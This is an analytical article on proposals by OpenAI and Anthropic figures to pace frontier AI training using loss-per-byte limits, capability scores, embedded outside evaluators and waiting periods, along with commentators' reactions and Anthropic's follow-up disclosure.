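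Outside evaluators embedded in the companies would check the results. 机器之心 reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to such evaluators. With access similar to an employee's, the evaluators could test unreleased models, which are the ones most likely to speed up research. They could also keep a private test text and measure every company's loss per byte on it, which would solve much of the problem of incomparable units. Kaplan would add a waiting period, suggested by Amodei, of some days between training a new frontier model and using it for research on AI capabilities, so that evaluators can examine it first.

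This is a better plan than a limit on loss alone, but it is harder to agree on. Someone has to choose a threshold for each measure and decide what happens when the measures conflict, for example when a model's loss is over the limit and its capability score is not.

### Reactions to the proposal

People who follow AI safety mostly welcomed the data but were more divided about the limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Ajeya Cotra of METR was very glad that OpenAI had published and hoped other companies would follow. She called perplexity a natural metric to track and limit under many possible pacing arrangements.

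Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures. He would not wait for companies to make their numbers comparable, because at first he cares most about how each company's models change over time. That is sensible for disclosure, but a common limit requires comparable numbers, as Manheim's objection about tokenizers shows.

Manheim is more critical and considers any limit that covers only pretraining fundamentally insufficient. Because the risk is high and poorly understood, he would first stop all training until companies have agreed on rules. That would avoid choosing a number in a hurry, but he is asking far more of the companies than Pachocki is, and they haven't yet agreed to Pachocki's request.

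Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on what models can do. While companies hold their models below a limit, their researchers keep finding better algorithms. If efficiency triples each year, a company that waits two years could get nine times as much out of the same chips, and a rival that stole the methods could use them immediately. Pachocki's milestone also requires strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon know how to get it. He would rather limit computing power or delay deployment.

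The point about accumulated algorithms is serious, and it applies to Kaplan's capability scores as much as to loss. A measure of how fast AI research is moving would at least show the backlog growing. Pachocki would presumably answer that researchers could use the waiting time to build the better monitors.

### Anthropic's reply as a test of disclosure

On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their perplexity scores. He wrote that if Anthropic thought the metric was poor, it should explain why, and complained that it had not named a concrete alternative. Kaplan did all three in a post four days later. He presents the post as a response "in kind" to Pachocki's article, which he calls a valuable contribution.

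OpenAI's disclosure prompted one from Anthropic within 12 days. Anthropic went further in one respect, giving the losses and capability scores of three unreleased models, while OpenAI had given only the loss of one.

But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Amodei had already called for pacing, and Kaplan needed Anthropic's own data to argue against relying on loss. Anthropic also had less to lose by publishing second, because OpenAI had already revealed its position. Google and the Chinese developers have less reason to join the exchange.

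Publishing a curve also demands much less of a company than stopping work, so Anthropic's quick reply is weak evidence that companies would follow each other in accepting a limit. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models' weights, 机器之心 reports. A delay by OpenAI or Google in response would be much stronger evidence.
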